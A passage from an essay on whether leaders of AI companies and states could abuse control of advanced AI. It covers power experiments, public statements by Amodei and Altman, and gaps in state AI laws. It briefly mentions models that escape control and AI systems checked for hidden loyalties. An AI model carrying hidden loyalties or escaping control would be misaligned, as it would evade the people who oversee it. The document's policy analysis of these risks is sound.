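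Researchers could test most of these predictions without waiting for decisive AI. For instance, they could give senior executives either a flattering or a candid AI adviser for several months, then ask colleagues who didn't know which adviser each executive had to rate how the executives handled disputes. They could also repeat the die experiment with people who manage large budgets. But no ethical experiment could remove every check on a person at once, and studying historical cases instead would bring back all the problems of selection.

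### What AI leaders have said about the temptation

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay by Amodei, one of the people closest to this position. After discussing authoritarian governments, he calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" because they control the data centres and the most capable models, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. He wrote that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny", and that AI is "such a glittering prize" that societies would find it hard to restrain at all.

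Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the ambition to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match human intelligence, to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that corrupts most of those who touch it. He made the comparison in a blog post in April 2026, after someone allegedly threw an incendiary device at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes the post, in which the ring is "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself, and "makes people do crazy things". According to The Decoder, his answer was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring". He was also proud of having resisted Elon Musk's push for one-sided control of OpenAI.

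The corruption Altman describes starts before anyone has the power, with the wish to be the one who gets it. Most of the experiments can't test this, because the experimenters gave people power without making them compete for it.

Later that month, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". He wrote that AI companies should not be the only ones making the key decisions about AI, and that OpenAI deserved "an enormous amount of scrutiny". He also allowed for periods when OpenAI would give people less power over AI in exchange for more resilience, and said the company would be open about changes to its principles.

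In August, Altman described how good intentions could lead to concentrated control of AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports him saying that some people are so frightened of AI's risks that they feel a need to protect the world, and would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley takes this as a dig at Amodei. Altman's comment is close to Creighton's point that wrongdoing troubles people's consciences less when they do it for an institution. But any company could reason this way, including one that thinks it must win so that a worse rival does not.

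Some people in the industry have discussed concentration as a plan. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Describing this proposal doesn't mean he endorsed it, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power.

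Such statements may not predict how AI leaders would act. In the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, most high-power leaders broke a norm that they had endorsed beforehand, and their endorsements were probably sincere. The AI leaders also gave up little by making their statements, and each chief executive gains if the public worries about a rival having too much control. Employees, journalists and courts can at least quote the statements back to the leaders as a standard.

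Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both measures show some willingness to give up speed, but they are meant to make AI safer and do not limit what Anthropic's own leaders may do with it. The company imposed them on itself, so it can presumably lift them.

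Amodei has also said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that no one voted for companies to build AGI, and that people would not do so if asked. His second claim is a guess, but the first fairly describes how these leaders got their positions. Shareholders, boards and founders chose them, whereas the Brazilian mayors, including those who stole, had to win an election.

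### Do the state laws reach leaders?

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced AI. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes all three as transparency laws. Developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests, and report critical safety incidents. Anthropic supported the laws, but Amodei now considers them insufficient.

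These AI laws barely touch the conduct discussed here. California's comes closest, because it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally as well as from releasing them. But it defines catastrophic risk as mass casualties or very large property damage caused by a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. That definition might not cover a chief executive who quietly used a company's best model to manipulate a regulator or spy on critics, because the executive would be supervising the model closely and might not cause harm on that scale. Other laws would forbid much of that conduct, but they could be enforced only if someone discovered it.

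California also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports could indirectly expose a leader. This protection will matter less if AI takes over employees' work, because fewer people will be there to report anything, the problem that Davidson and colleagues describe. The Illinois law adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors would help guard against this kind of abuse if they checked who had given the AI which instructions, but an audit of safety procedures need not include that check. None of the three laws is aimed at a president or a general who controls such AI through the state.

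Amodei proposes going further, with compulsory testing and audits modelled on aviation and a power to block or reverse a model's release. These measures would do little to constrain a leader who used a model before releasing it, or never released it. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures that address this risk more directly, such as checking AI systems for hidden loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

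Any of these rules would need someone able to enforce it. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on an OpenAI blog, opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough against "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison's answer was to set ambitious officials against one another, much as Altman and Brockman hope competition will restrain AI companies. Rivals can restrain one another only while they are strong enough to resist, which they no longer are once one of them has a decisive advantage.
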